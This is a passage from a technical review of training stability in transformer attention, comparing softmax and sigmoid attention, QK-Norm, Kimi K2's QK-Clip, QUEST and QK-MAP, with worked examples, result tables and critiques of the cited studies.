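| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 18 | failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

The tied model reached a slightly lower loss than the best dot-product model, but it needed 12 layers instead of 8. These models applied layer normalisation after each block, an arrangement that also failed in the Apple group's deep translation models. Dot-product transformers now train at much greater depths, so this result is mainly of historical interest, but it does show that a provable limit on sensitivity can come with steadier training and only a modest drawback.

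### How sigmoid attention works

Sigmoid attention computes each weight from its own score:

p_j = 1/(1 + e^(−(s_j + b)))

Here b is a bias, a constant added to every score. Unlike the sigmoid kernel that Hong and Lee tested, this version does not divide each weight by its row's total, so the weights in a row can add up to anything between 0 and N.

For the scores 2, 1 and 0 from the first worked example, with b = −log 3, the sigmoid weights are 0.71, 0.48 and 0.25, which add up to 1.44. If the first score rises to 4, its weight rises to 0.95 and the others do not change. Under softmax, the same change would cut the second token's weight from 0.245 to 0.047.

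Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, found that the initial value of the bias b matters a great deal. If b is 0 and the scores start near 0, every weight is about 1/2. With 4,096 tokens, the weights then sum to about 2,048, and the attention output dominates the rest of the network. Setting b = −log N, where N is the number of tokens, starts each weight at about 1/N, so the weights sum to about 1.

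Each sigmoid weight p depends only on its own score, with derivative p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. The Jacobian is therefore diagonal, with a spectral norm of at most 1/4, half the limit for softmax. Like the softmax limit, this one covers only the step from scores to weights. With tokens 0, R and −R and b = −log 3, the derivative of the output is 0.25 + 0.375R², which grows without bound as R increases, so sigmoid attention has no global Lipschitz constant either.

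For the whole layer, Ramapuram and colleagues proved that the Jacobian's norm is at most

‖W_V‖ × (N p_max + 2N g_max ‖W_Q W_Kᵀ‖ × the mean squared length of the input vectors)

where p_max is the largest possible weight and g_max the largest possible value of p(1 − p) over the range of the scores. The formula depends on the average squared length of the inputs, not on the longest one, so a single very long vector among thousands matters less.

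However, with b = −log N and scores of up to μ, the factor N p_max can be as large as e^μ, until it levels off at N. If every score is far above log N, every weight is close to 1 and the spectral norm of the attention matrix approaches N, whereas under softmax it never exceeds √N. For 4,096 tokens, these limits are 4,096 and 64, so the value route can amplify gradients far more in sigmoid attention. The bias prevents this at the start of training but not later. But in the group's measurements with this bias, sigmoid attention had smaller Jacobian norms than softmax, and both were well below their theoretical limits.

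### Quality and remaining instability

Ramapuram and colleagues trained language models with both functions and averaged their accuracy over a set of benchmarks:

| Model | Softmax | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 2,048 tokens | 49.4% | 49.5% |
| 1 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | 49.2% | 48.2% |
| The same, with normalised attention output | 49.4% | 50.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens, with normalised attention output | 59.0% | 59.6% |

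The group attributes the one-point deficit at 4,096 tokens to slight instabilities. Adding a normalisation layer to the attention output removed the deficit, which suggests that the size of the output was the problem. That would make sense because softmax produces an average of the values, while sigmoid attention produces a sum of unrestricted size.

Controlling the scores also remained necessary. In language models of up to 440 million parameters, both functions were much less sensitive to the learning rate with QK-Norm than without it. In a 255-million-parameter speech recogniser, removing QK-Norm from sigmoid attention caused spikes in the loss and the gradients. With QK-Norm, the recogniser got 5.1% to 5.5% of words wrong on the harder test set, depending on how it encoded position, compared with 5.4% to 5.7% for softmax. Image classifiers, however, trained well without QK-Norm, but lost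 one point of accuracy without LayerScale, a learned multiplier that keeps each block's contribution small early in training.

### Softmax and sigmoid in single-cell models

*Better Models, Faster Training* (Sadashivaiah, Dasoulas and colleagues, 2026), a comparison released by the drug company Merck in April 2026, makes a stronger claim for stability. The group trained transformers on single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in an individual cell. Each active gene is a token, and the model learns to fill in the 15% of genes hidden during training. Several regulatory programs can act on a gene at once, so the group argues that a head should be able to attend strongly to many genes without taking weight from any of them.

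They trained four 12-layer models with 160 million parameters each, one for each combination of attention function and context length (2,048 or 4,096 tokens). They trained each model for about one pass through 131.6 million cells, with a learning rate of 0.0001 and gradients clipped at a norm of 1. All four runs converged smoothly. The table gives the loss on six held-out datasets.

| Dataset | Softmax, 2K | Sigmoid, 2K | Softmax, 4K | Sigmoid, 4K |
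|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescent brain | 2.648 | 2.645 | 2.537 | 2.526 |
| Blood, ageing adults | 3.175 | 3.157 | 2.985 | 2.950 |
| Healthy colon | 2.619 | 2.616 | 2.464 | 2.448 |
| Heart | 3.017 | 3.019 | 2.631 | 2.615 |
| Blood, Indonesian adults | 2.507 | 2.503 | 2.401 | 2.385 |
| Lung transplants | 2.578 | 2.575 | 2.376 | 2.362 |

Sadashivaiah and colleagues say sigmoid was better on every dataset at both lengths, but softmax was slightly ahead on the heart data at 2K. Sigmoid's average advantage was 0.005 at 2K and 0.018 at 4K. For comparison, doubling the context lowered the softmax loss by 0.19. They trained each model once, with the same random seed, and their confidence intervals do not cover variation between training runs. The 4K results all favor sigmoid and may well be real, but most of the 2K differences are too small to interpret.

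The group also reports that sigmoid separated cell types 25% better, but that figure comes from the heart dataset alone. On four of the six datasets, sigmoid had the better combined score for how well the models' vectors preserved biological structure.

Sigmoid attention was also faster, partly because a new GPU program skips the padding added to short sequences. Complete runs of the 160-million-parameter model took 653 GPU hours with sigmoid and 717 with softmax at 2K, and 896 and 934 at 4K. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the savings projected from short timing runs were 2.1% at 2K and 7.5% at 8K. The softmax models used a different GPU program, so some of the gain may come from the implementation.

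In a stress test, the group trained one softmax model and one sigmoid model on 8,192-token sequences without gradient clipping. The softmax model's loss fell from about 10 to 3 over 40,000 steps, then jumped back to 10 around step 55,600. Its gradient norm rose from about 100 to 1.6 million, and the largest score in its first layer rose from about 20 to 230 million. The sigmoid model completed all 80,000 steps with gradient norms between 10 and 100.

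### Does the theory explain the divergence?

Sadashivaiah and colleagues attribute the failure to softmax. They argue that its sensitivity grows exponentially with the size of the scores, whereas sigmoid's derivative never exceeds 1/4. Nair's proof rules out this exponential growth, since softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 however large the scores are, which is twice sigmoid's bound.

The exponential bound comes from Castin and colleagues' result for the whole attention layer, where the exponent is the squared length of the input vectors. A sequence needs about e^(2γR²) tokens to reach the bound, where γ depends on the query and key matrices. Castin and colleagues estimate γR² at 100 to 1,000 for BERT and GPT-2, so the sequence would need at least e^200 tokens. They call the bound too pessimistic in practice.

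The softmax Jacobian shrinks once one token leads clearly, and with scores in the hundreds of millions almost any lead is large enough. This contradicts the Merck group's additional argument that the Jacobian grows as attention concentrates. Castin and colleagues proved that, as the input vectors grow very long, only the value route contributes to the layer's sensitivity unless the top scores tie exactly. The sensitivity is then at most about ‖W_V‖√N, and √N is 91 for 8,192 tokens. Two layers in which every token attended to the same one could therefore amplify a gradient more than 8,000-fold. This is only a possible explanation for much of the explosion, because the Merck group did not report attention entropy or the norm of the attention matrix.

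Layer normalisation controls the vectors entering the first attention layer, so scores of 230 million must come mainly from growth in the parameters. Under softmax, adding the same number to every score in a row does not change the attention weights, so the loss does not constrain the overall level of the scores. A huge maximum score therefore does not prove that attention was sharp. Under sigmoid, the overall level directly affects the weights.

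The group also describes the constant in its version of the layer bound for sigmoid as independent of sequence length and score size, but the original contains N p_max, which depends on both. Small derivatives do not guarantee stable training, since Ramapuram and colleagues saw loss spikes in sigmoid models without QK-Norm.

In the stress test, sigmoid attention remained stable under one demanding training setup where softmax attention did not, but the test used only one seed and one learning rate. Two more softmax runs at 8,192 tokens, one with clipping and one with QK-Norm, would show whether replacing softmax was necessary.

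### When tokens stop competing

Softmax weights each token relative to the others. Suppose one of 4,096 tokens has a score of 13 and the rest have 0. Softmax gives the high-scoring token 99% of the weight. Sigmoid with b = −log N also gives it a weight of 0.99, but the other tokens still have a combined weight of about 1, which adds roughly the average of their values to the output. If every score then rises by 3, the softmax weights don't change, while the combined weight of the other tokens under sigmoid rises to 20. To keep that combined weight small, a sigmoid head has to learn to push irrelevant scores well below zero, and further below as the number of tokens grows unless the bias adjusts.

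Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, analysed a task for which competition between tokens is optimal. The answer depends on a single token at a random position, and a hidden direction in the token vectors gives a noisy clue about which one. The best possible prediction weights each token's answer by the probability that the token is the relevant one. In their model, this probability is the exponential of the token's score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens, which is softmax. They proved that softmax attains the lowest possible error and linear attention does not. From numerical comparisons with a sigmoid-shaped function and a normalised kernel, they concluded that both the exponential and the normalisation contribute to softmax's advantage.

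The result assumes that exactly one token matters. If ten genes each carry part of the answer, their probabilities of being relevant need not add up to one, so this justification for a fixed total no longer applies. None of the benchmarks in the Apple group's language comparison requires finding one fact in a long text, so they don't show whether sigmoid models perform worse at that task. *Softmax Linear Attention (2026)* treats the lack of competition as a defect in less compute-intensive forms of attention, and restores some competition with a softmax across heads.

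Competition among tokens doesn't guarantee good retrieval either. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) reports experiments in which adding up to 4,000 tokens of background text caused more tokens to outrank the fact the model needed. Sigmoid attention would not fix this, because it ranks tokens by score just as softmax does.

A fixed total is also a problem when nothing in the text is relevant, because the head must still assign all its weight. Language models usually put it on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. By that measure, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink. The first token's value vector was unusually short, so these heads added little to the output.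 Their entropy is low because they are nearly inactive, not because they have found useful information.

Models of up to 1 billion parameters with unnormalised sigmoid attention did not develop sinks. In a model of about 60 million parameters, sigmoid reached a validation loss of 3.70, against 3.73 for softmax and 3.74 for sigmoid weights rescaled to sum to one. The gap is small, but it suggests that not forcing the weights to sum to one helped more than the sigmoid's shape did. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on a task where the model should respond only at a trigger token, softmax needs a sink everywhere else. In its experiment, ReLU attention solved the task about as accurately as softmax, with almost no weight on the first token.

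A model can avoid sinks without giving up competition. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a learned gate on the output of softmax attention eliminated them in models with 1 billion and 15 billion parameters. Another method adds a learned constant e^c to the softmax denominator. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) includes a proof that this is the same as multiplying every softmax weight by

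1/(1 + e^c/Z)

where Z is the sum of the exponentiated scores. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, Z is 11.1. If e^c is also 11.1, the weights halve to 0.33, 0.12 and 0.05. If all three scores then fall by 3, the tokens keep the same relative shares but their total drops to about 5%. The head can thus compare tokens and still ignore all of them. Because the constant acts like one extra token with a fixed score and no value, the sensitivity of the weights to the scores is still at most 1/2.

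## Normalising and clipping queries and keys in large models

Most builders of large models keep both softmax and dot products. To stop the attention scores from growing, they either normalise the queries and keys whenever the model computes them or shrink the weight matrices that produce them.

### Divergence in Google's vision transformers

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga et al., 2023) reports that models of about 8 billion parameters diverged after a few thousand training steps. Their attention scores had become extremely large, and attention was almost one-hot, with entropy near zero. The Google team applied layer normalisation to the queries and keys before the dot product, and the 22-billion-parameter model, ViT-22B, then trained stably.

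Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced the failure in language models small enough to train many times by using high learning rates. With normalised queries and keys, the models trained stably at learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, although larger models were still more sensitive to the learning rate. Without normalisation, every run whose largest attention score exceeded about 10,000 diverged. The group extrapolated how the largest score grew with model size to predict that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would diverge at a learning rate of 0.01, and confirmed the prediction by training that model.

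This evidence is more specific than the σReparam results, because normalising the queries and keys doesn't modify the value or feed-forward matrices. It shows that growing scores contribute to these failures, but not that low entropy causes them, since normalisation also limits the size of the scores and alters the gradients.

### How QK-Norm works

The most common version of QK-Norm today uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates:

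q̂ = g_q ⊙ q / RMS(q), where RMS(q) = √((q₁² + … + q_d²)/d + ε)

Here g_q is a list of learned gains, one per coordinate, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Keys get the same treatment with their own gains. If every gain is 1, the normalised vectors have length √d, and the score becomes

q̂·k̂/√d = √d cos θ

where θ is the angle between the query and the key. In a head with 64 coordinates, every score then lies between −8 and 8, however large W_Q and W_K become.

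QK-Norm also changes how W_Q and W_K are updated during training. With QK-Norm, doubling W_Q leaves the scores unchanged and halves the gradient for W_Q. In standard attention, growth in either matrix can enlarge the gradient for the other, and QK-Norm prevents this feedback.

The learned gains can still sharpen attention. Suppose a query has a cosine of 0.5 with one key and 0 with 1,023 others, and every gain equals g. The top score then leads by 4g²:

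| Gain g | Lead of the top score | Top token's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.9999 |

Doubling the gains moves this head from nearly flat to nearly one-hot attention. The gains effectively set a temperature that training can lower without limit. This is consistent with Hong and Lee's observation that entropy fell in layers where unclipped gains grew.

QK-Norm prevents runaway scores, but it doesn't guarantee that small changes in the queries and keys have small effects on attention. As with kernel attention, the division makes attention more sensitive when the vectors are short. The same small change can turn a query with a root mean square of 0.01 about 100 times as far as one with a root mean square of 1. With a typical ε of one millionth, the factor can reach 1,000.

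### Kimi K2 and QK-Clip

A simpler approach is to cap the scores. Google's Gemma 2 replaces each score s with 50 tanh(s/50), which never exceeds 50. This leaves small scores almost unchanged but compresses large ones. Scores of 200 and 300 become 49.97 and 50.00, so the gap between them shrinks from 100 to 0.03, and a row that was one-hot now gives the two positions nearly equal weights.

*Kimi K2* (2025), the Kimi Team's technical report on a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot, objects that the dot products can still grow out of control before the cap applies. The problem arose when Moonshot switched from AdamW to Muon. In a test model with 53 billion parameters, of which 9 billion were active for each token, the largest attention score passed 1,000 within 15,000 steps. Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, acts on the weights after each update:

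1. Update all the weights with Muon as usual.
2. For each head, take the largest score that it produced anywhere in the current batch. The model has already computed this during the forward pass.
3. If that score S exceeds a threshold, which was 100 for Kimi K2, calculate γ = 100/S. Otherwise leave the head alone.
4. Multiply the head's W_Q and W_K by √γ each, which multiplies its scores by γ.

For instance, if a head's largest score is 400, γ is 1/4 and both matrices are halved, so the same inputs would then give a largest score of 100. QK-Clip doesn't change the scores in the current step, so it doesn't affect that step's gradients.

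Kimi K2 needs a slightly different rule because its queries and keys each have a content part and a position part, and all heads share the position part of the key. Shrinking that shared part would also affect heads that don't need clipping. QK-Clip therefore leaves it unchanged, multiplies the position part of the query by γ, and multiplies both content parts by √γ. The content and position contributions to the score are then both multiplied by γ.

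Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The largest attention score quickly rose to the clipping threshold of 100, stayed there for about 30% of training, then fell and remained below it. About 500 of the model's 3,904 heads (12.7%) needed clipping at least once during the first 70,000 steps, and none needed it after that. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, clipping at a threshold of 30 had a negligible effect on the loss.

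This is strong evidence that very large models can train stably with clipping. The evidence that Kimi K2 needed clipping is indirect, because it comes from the attention scores in the 53-billion-parameter test rather than from an unclipped version of Kimi K2.

A threshold of 100 barely limits sharpness, because attention over 1,024 tokens is already nearly one-hot when the top score exceeds the others by about 11.5. If a head's two highest scores are 400 and 320, clipping reduces them to 100 and 80, and the top token still gets practically all the attention. Kimi K2's training record therefore suggests that trainers can prevent loss spikes by controlling the size of the scores, without keeping entropy high. This evidence is not conclusive, because we cannot tell from a head's largest score how sharp its attention usually is.

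*Kimi K2* also offers a hypothesis about why Muon causes more trouble than Adam. Muon makes all the singular values of its update equal, whereas Adam's updates concentrate on a few directions. An update that covers every direction may be more likely to align with the directions that W_Q and W_K already stretch most, and so stretch them further. Because the attention score depends on the product of the two matrices, their growth compounds.

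The size of a single update is evidence against the hypothesis. To match Adam, Moonshot scales Muon's updates so that their entries have a typical size of 0.2 times the learning rate. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix, every singular value of a Muon update is then 6.4 times the learning rate. The largest singular value of an Adam update with the same typical entry size is between 6.4 and 205 times the learning rate. Muon's largest singular value is therefore the smallest possible for that entry size, so the hypothesis requires Muon's updates to reinforce the same directions much more consistently than Adam's do.

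### QK-Norm with compressed keys

Moonshot did not use QK-Norm because Kimi K2 has multi-head latent attention (MLA), a memory-saving design from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A language model normally stores the keys and values of all previous tokens while it generates text. With MLA, it stores a much shorter vector c_t for each token t, from which it could reconstruct the keys. It doesn't need to do so, because

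q·(c_t W) = (q Wᵀ)·c_t

where W is the matrix that turns the short vector into a key. The model can transform the query once and compare it directly with every stored vector. But QK-Norm requires the root mean square of each full key, which the model never reconstructs for past tokens. *Kimi K2* concludes that QK-Norm cannot be used with MLA.

Han, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *QK-Normed MLA*, showed that it can. The learned gains are the same for every token, so the model can absorb them into the transformed query. The only part of the normalisation that varies between keys is a single number, 1/RMS(k_t). The model can calculate this number when token t arrives, store it beside c_t and discard the full key. Each later score is then

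(q̃·c_t) / RMS(k_t)

where q̃ is the normalised and transformed query. Apart from rounding, the result is identical to ordinary QK-Norm. (The position part is small enough to store in full, so the model normalises it separately.) In a test on one layer as wide as those in DeepSeek-V3, the extra numbers took 2 megabytes on top of a 72-megabyte store. Generating a token took 1.0% to 1.9% longer, for contexts of 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

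The group then compared QK-Norm with QK-Clip in 400-million-parameter MLA models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The QK-Norm model had a lower training loss throughout. It averaged 46.3% on eight language benchmarks, against 44.8% for QK-Clip, and did better on seven of them. The QK-Norm model also had a lower perplexity on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage (14.2, against 16.3 for QK-Clip).

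Moonshot found that clipping barely changed the loss, so the gap probably arises more because QK-Norm helps than because QK-Clip hurts. An unclipped model in the same comparison would have shown whether this is correct.

Han and colleagues also ran a stress test at a learning rate of 0.02, far above what they would recommend. The QK-Clip model's scores grew rapidly and its gradients became invalid numbers at step 884, while the QK-Norm model kept learning. One likely reason is that QK-Norm applies within every forward pass, while QK-Clip corrects a head only after a batch has produced excessive scores. A large enough update can therefore do harm before QK-Clip's next correction.

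### Methods in open models

QK-Norm is the more common choice. *Large Language Models Without QK-Normalization* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) lists OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, Alibaba's Qwen 3, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Chameleon among the open models that use it. Gemma 3 replaced the capped attention scores of Gemma 2 with QK-Norm.

Kimi K2 remains the main example of QK-Clip, and Moonshot has since redesigned its attention layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the text network of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, has 93 layers. Of these, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which has no softmax over tokens, and 24 use a gated version of DeepSeek's sparse attention. Softmax scores can therefore explode in only about a quarter of the layers.

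### Runaway gains in Kumo Tabular

The danger from learned gains appeared in practice in Kumo Tabular, a family of three models that NVIDIA released in November 2026, with 27 million, 61 million and 214 million parameters. The models predict a table's missing labels from its labelled rows, without training on that table. Attention has to stay sharp even when only a few of tens of thousands of rows are relevant, so the models use a version of Scalable-Softmax, whose multiplier grows with the input length.

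In *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular*, Qu, Hudovernik and colleagues (2026) describe two failures during development. In a run without QK-Norm, the query and key matrices grew, and then the gradient norm and the loss jumped. The group then added QK-Norm with learned gains, along with a separate learned scale for each coordinate of the query. The loss stayed almost flat, but the gains and scales in the first layer of the main transformer kept growing, and the gradient norm eventually rose too.

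The factors multiply, so their growth compounds. If the query gains, the key gains and the query scale each double, the scores become eight times larger, even though QK-Norm fixes the length of the underlying vectors.

The group suspects a feedback loop between the sharpness of attention and the size of its output. An average of many unrelated value vectors is short because they partly cancel. With 100 unrelated vectors of length 1, uniform attention gives an output of length about 0.1, while one-hot attention gives an output of length 1. If a larger output lowers the loss, training tends to sharpen attention, which enlarges the output further. Normalising the attention output stabilised the development runs, which supports this account, but it reduced accuracy in short tests.

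The released models instead use QK-Norm without gains. Each head has a single learned coefficient for its length-dependent factor, and weight decay pulls that coefficient towards zero. Heads can still differ in sharpness, but only one number per head can grow. With this change, training was stable enough to use 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which helped shorten a 100,000-step run from 6.95 to 5.08 hours.

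Weight decay only weakly limits the coefficients. AdamW moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per step, while a decay setting of 0.01 shrinks it by 0.01 times the learning rate times its current value, so the two balance only when the coefficient reaches about 100. When the group trained regression models, which predict numbers instead of categories, in the BF16 format, the average coefficient in the same layer grew to about 30 times its value in FP16. Predictions got worse, so the group used FP16 for the first stage of training. BF16 stores fewer significant digits than FP16, so rounding errors can apparently also drive this growth.

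### What the lengths of queries and keys do

Some researchers object that QK-Norm discards useful information. Without normalisation, the score is

q·k/√d = ‖q‖ ‖k‖ cos θ / √d

Lengthening a query multiplies every score in its row by the same factor, which sharpens that token's attention. Lengthening a key scales that key's score with every query, so the key receives more attention from queries that point in roughly its direction and less from queries that point away.

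For example, take a head with 64 coordinates and three keys whose cosines with the query are 0.5, 0.3 and 0:

| Lengths | Attention weights |
|---|---|
| Query and all keys 8 | 0.82, 0.17, 0.02 |
| Query 16, all keys 8 | 0.96, 0.04, 0.00 |
| Query 8, second key 16 | 0.31, 0.69, 0.01 |

QK-Norm with gains of 1 would give the first row of weights in all three cases. Learned gains wouldn't restore the differences, because the same gains apply to every token.

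To test whether models use this information, Tao and colleagues took trained models of 190 million parameters and swapped the lengths of keys, but not their directions, between tokens at the same position in different texts. This raised the loss by 0.188 in a standard model but by only 0.0001 in a QK-Norm model. Swapping query lengths raised the standard model's loss by only 0.017, so key length seems to matter much more than query length.

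However, this QK-Norm model normalises the queries of all 12 heads together as one vector of 768 coordinates, and does the same for the keys. This fixes the total length, but the length within each head can still vary from token to token. When the group swapped key lengths within each head separately, the loss rose by 0.628 in the QK-Norm model and 0.769 in the standard one. The QK-Norm model therefore still relied on key length within individual heads, though somewhat less than the standard model did.

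This version also sets a looser limit on attention scores. With gains of 1, a head's score can reach 768/√64 = 96 if all the length of both the query and the key falls in that head, compared with 8 when the model normalises each head separately. For the group's 7-billion-parameter model, the corresponding limits are 362 and 11.3.

### QUEST and the case for free queries

*QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026) proposes normalising only the keys. Each key has length 1, the query keeps its length, and the score is ‖q‖ cos θ, with no further division. The length of a token's query can still control how sharply it attends, but a token can't receive extra attention just because its key is long.

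The QUEST paper argues that standard attention can get stuck on misleading clues. If a token helps to reduce the loss early on, its key grows, which draws more attention to it and reduces the gradient for other tokens. QUEST prevents this, and it also breaks one side of the loop in which queries and keys speed up each other's growth. Queries can still grow without limit, so the scores aren't bounded, but query lengths stabilised in the paper's vision transformers.

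They tested the idea on a one-layer transformer that had to find one unusual vector in a sequence and report its label. In about half the training examples, an easier clue also identified the vector. Across a range of learning rates and weight-decay settings, QUEST learned the correct rule in 58% of runs, while QK-Norm almost never did. They attribute the difference to QK-Norm discarding vector lengths, which help to identify the unusual vector.

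That explanation seems incomplete, because QUEST discards the lengths of the keys too. The model's output is computed from a single class token, whose query is the same for every input. The length of that query is therefore one learned number, and QK-Norm with a learned scale can represent exactly the same attention patterns. The difference must come from how the two models train, perhaps because the scale starts at a different value or changes at a different rate.

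The group also trained ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on ImageNet for 300 epochs. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard | 72.6% |
| QUEST (normalised keys) | 73.4% |
| Normalised queries only | 72.7% |
| QK-Norm, one learned scale per head | 72.5% |
| QK-Norm, a gain per coordinate, shared by all heads | 71.6% |
| QK-Norm, a gain per coordinate in every head | 71.9% |

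Govindarajan and colleagues attribute QK-Norm's lower accuracy to limited expressivity, since all tokens in a head must share one sharpness setting. But the version with one scale per head lost only 0.1 points, while the more expressive version, with a gain for every coordinate in every head, scored 0.6 points lower. The extra gains seem to have made training worse, which is consistent with NVIDIA's decision to remove them.

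Training larger models with standard attention crashed under the same family of recipe. ViT-B reached 79.7% with QUEST and 79.0% with QK-Norm, while ViT-L reached 74.9% with QUEST and 72.5% with QK-Norm. These comparisons may exaggerate QUEST's advantage because they used the weakest QK-Norm variant in the table, which shares its gain parameters across heads. A better recipe made standard attention stable at both sizes, and QUEST then led it by 0.5 points for ViT-B and 0.2 for ViT-L.

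Results for language models are mixed. In the group's 90-million-parameter model, QUEST had a test perplexity of 28.5, compared with 28.6 for QK-Norm and 28.9 for standard attention. But when Tao and colleagues trained 190-million-parameter models, QUEST's perplexity on WikiText-103 was 116, worse than QK-Norm's 112 but better than standard attention's 123. One possible reason is that QUEST preserves query length, which had little effect in their swapping test, and removes key length, which had much more.

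### QK-MAP

Tao and colleagues instead try to keep information about length while preventing long inputs from producing long queries and keys. Their method, QK-MAP, first passes each token vector x through sines and cosines:

Φ(x) = (cos(xW_p + b), sin(xW_p + b))

W_p and b are learned, and the model computes queries and keys from Φ(x) but values from x. The squares of each matching sine and cosine add up to 1, so Φ(x) always has the same length, but its coordinates change when x gets longer. For example, with a single frequency of 1, an input of 1 becomes (0.54, 0.84) and an input of 2 becomes (−0.42, 0.91). An input about 6.28 larger would give the same pair again, but such repeats become rare with several frequencies.

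They trained models at five sizes, with nearly equal parameter counts for the three methods at each size. The table gives validation loss and average accuracy on eight benchmarks.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss: standard | Loss: QK-Norm | Loss: QK-MAP | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: QK-Norm | Accuracy: QK-MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 2 billion | 4.19 | 4.10 | 3.98 | 37.8% | 39.9% | 39.3% |
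| 370 million | 4 billion | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.45 | 45.4% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| 760 million | 8 billion | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.13 | 50.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.07 | 51.4% | 52.0% | 52.1% |
| 7 billion | 20 billion | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.86 | 55.9% | 55.5% | 56.8% |

QK-MAP had the lowest loss at every size, which is unlikely to be chance even though each model had only one seed. Its lead over standard attention shrank from 0.21 at 190 million parameters to 0.03 at 7 billion. The largest model was trained on fewer than three tokens per parameter, which is very little by current standards, so it is unclear whether the lead would last through a full training run.

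The reason for the improvement is also uncertain. Each attention block receives vectors that have already passed through RMSNorm, which removes most of the differences in their length, so QK-MAP has little input length left to preserve. It also adds a non-linear step before the queries and keys, and that alone might lower the loss. Replacing the sines and cosines with another non-linear function would be a useful control.

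QK-MAP also does not solve the problem that led model builders to adopt QK-Norm, which is exploding attention scores. These come mainly from growth in W_Q and W_K. If the input has D coordinates of unit size, the largest possible score in standard attention is D‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖/√d. The basic form of QK-MAP halves this maximum, but the maximum still grows with both matrices. All the standard models in this comparison finished training, so the experiments did not test whether QK-MAP could prevent divergence.

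Attention sinks usually form on the first token. In the 7-billion-parameter models, this token received an average of 3.4% of the attention with QK-MAP, 3.9% with standard attention and 4.2% with QK-Norm on 512-token texts. It would receive 1.3% if every token attended equally to itself and all earlier tokens. The differences between the three methods are small, and less attention to the first token isn't necessarily better, since a sink lets a head stay inactive when no token is relevant.

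The group also hid relevant sentences in unrelated text and measured how strongly the final token of a question attended to them, relative to the distracting text. With one hidden sentence, the ratio was 0.34 for QK-MAP, 0.27 for standard attention and 0.24 for QK-Norm. QK-MAP's advantage over QK-Norm grew from 25% at 32 tokens to 85% at 600. Even 600 tokens is short for what the paper calls long-context tests, since the models trained on sequences of 2,048. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the model answers correctly. Still, QK-Norm's low score is a reason to test how it affects retrieval at realistic lengths.

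### How much QK-Norm costs

QK-Norm appears to do very little harm in ordinary language modelling. In the five comparisons above, it lowered the validation loss by 0.09 and 0.02 at the two smallest sizes, made no difference at the next two, and raised it by 0.01 at 7 billion parameters. Its average accuracy was higher than standard attention's at three sizes and lower at two.

*IMU-1* (Grigorev, 2026) tested four changes to the architecture of a 70-million-parameter language model, one at a time. QK-Norm with a single learned gain helped most, slightly lowering the training loss from 3.247 to 3.227. The next best change, which mixes the first layer's values into later layers, lowered the loss to 3.234.

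Most of these comparisons use the same learning rate for every method, which probably understates the value of QK-Norm. Its main advantage is that models can train at learning rates where standard attention fails, as Wortsman and colleagues found. QK-LayerNorm also halved learning-rate sensitivity in Hong and Lee's small model. A fairer test would tune the learning rate separately for standard attention, QK-Norm, QUEST and QK-MAP, and train each long enough for runaway scores to appear. In Kumo Tabular, the gains grew for many thousands of steps before any problem appeared in the gradients.

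## Failed runs and what rescued them

Growing scores, falling entropy and large gradients tend to appear together in failed runs. To find out which one causes the failures, researchers have to change one while keeping the others fixed. The temperature cut in the Apple experiments changed both entropy and gradients, and QK-Norm affects all three. Some later studies come closer to separating them. But attention also sharpens in successful runs, so it helps to know why training sharpens it.

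### Why training sharpens attention

A head can often produce the same output with either spread-out or concentrated attention. If ten tokens have the same value vector, for example, attending equally to all ten gives the same output as attending to only one. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion asked which of these solutions training favours in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026).

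Their model has a single query and p tokens. Each token has a score a_j and a value vector v_j, and training can change both freely. The output is Σ s_j v_j, where the s_j are the softmax weights, and the loss is small when the output points strongly in a fixed direction β. Let u_j = β·v_j measure how much token j's value helps, and let m = Σ s_j u_j be the weighted average. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)) gives

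da_j/dt = γ s_j (u_j − m)

du_j/dt = γ ‖β‖² s_j

where γ = 1/(1 + e^m) shrinks as the loss falls. (The published equations for this case have a minus sign that doesn't belong there.) A token's score rises if its value helps more than the average, and its value improves in proportion to its weight. A small early lead therefore keeps growing.

Varre and colleagues proved that if the scores start equal and the u_j differ, the tokens never change order, the gaps between the u_j widen, and attention converges to a one-hot row. That row selects the token with the largest initial u_j. When the initial values are random, the selection depends on chance rather than the token's relevance.

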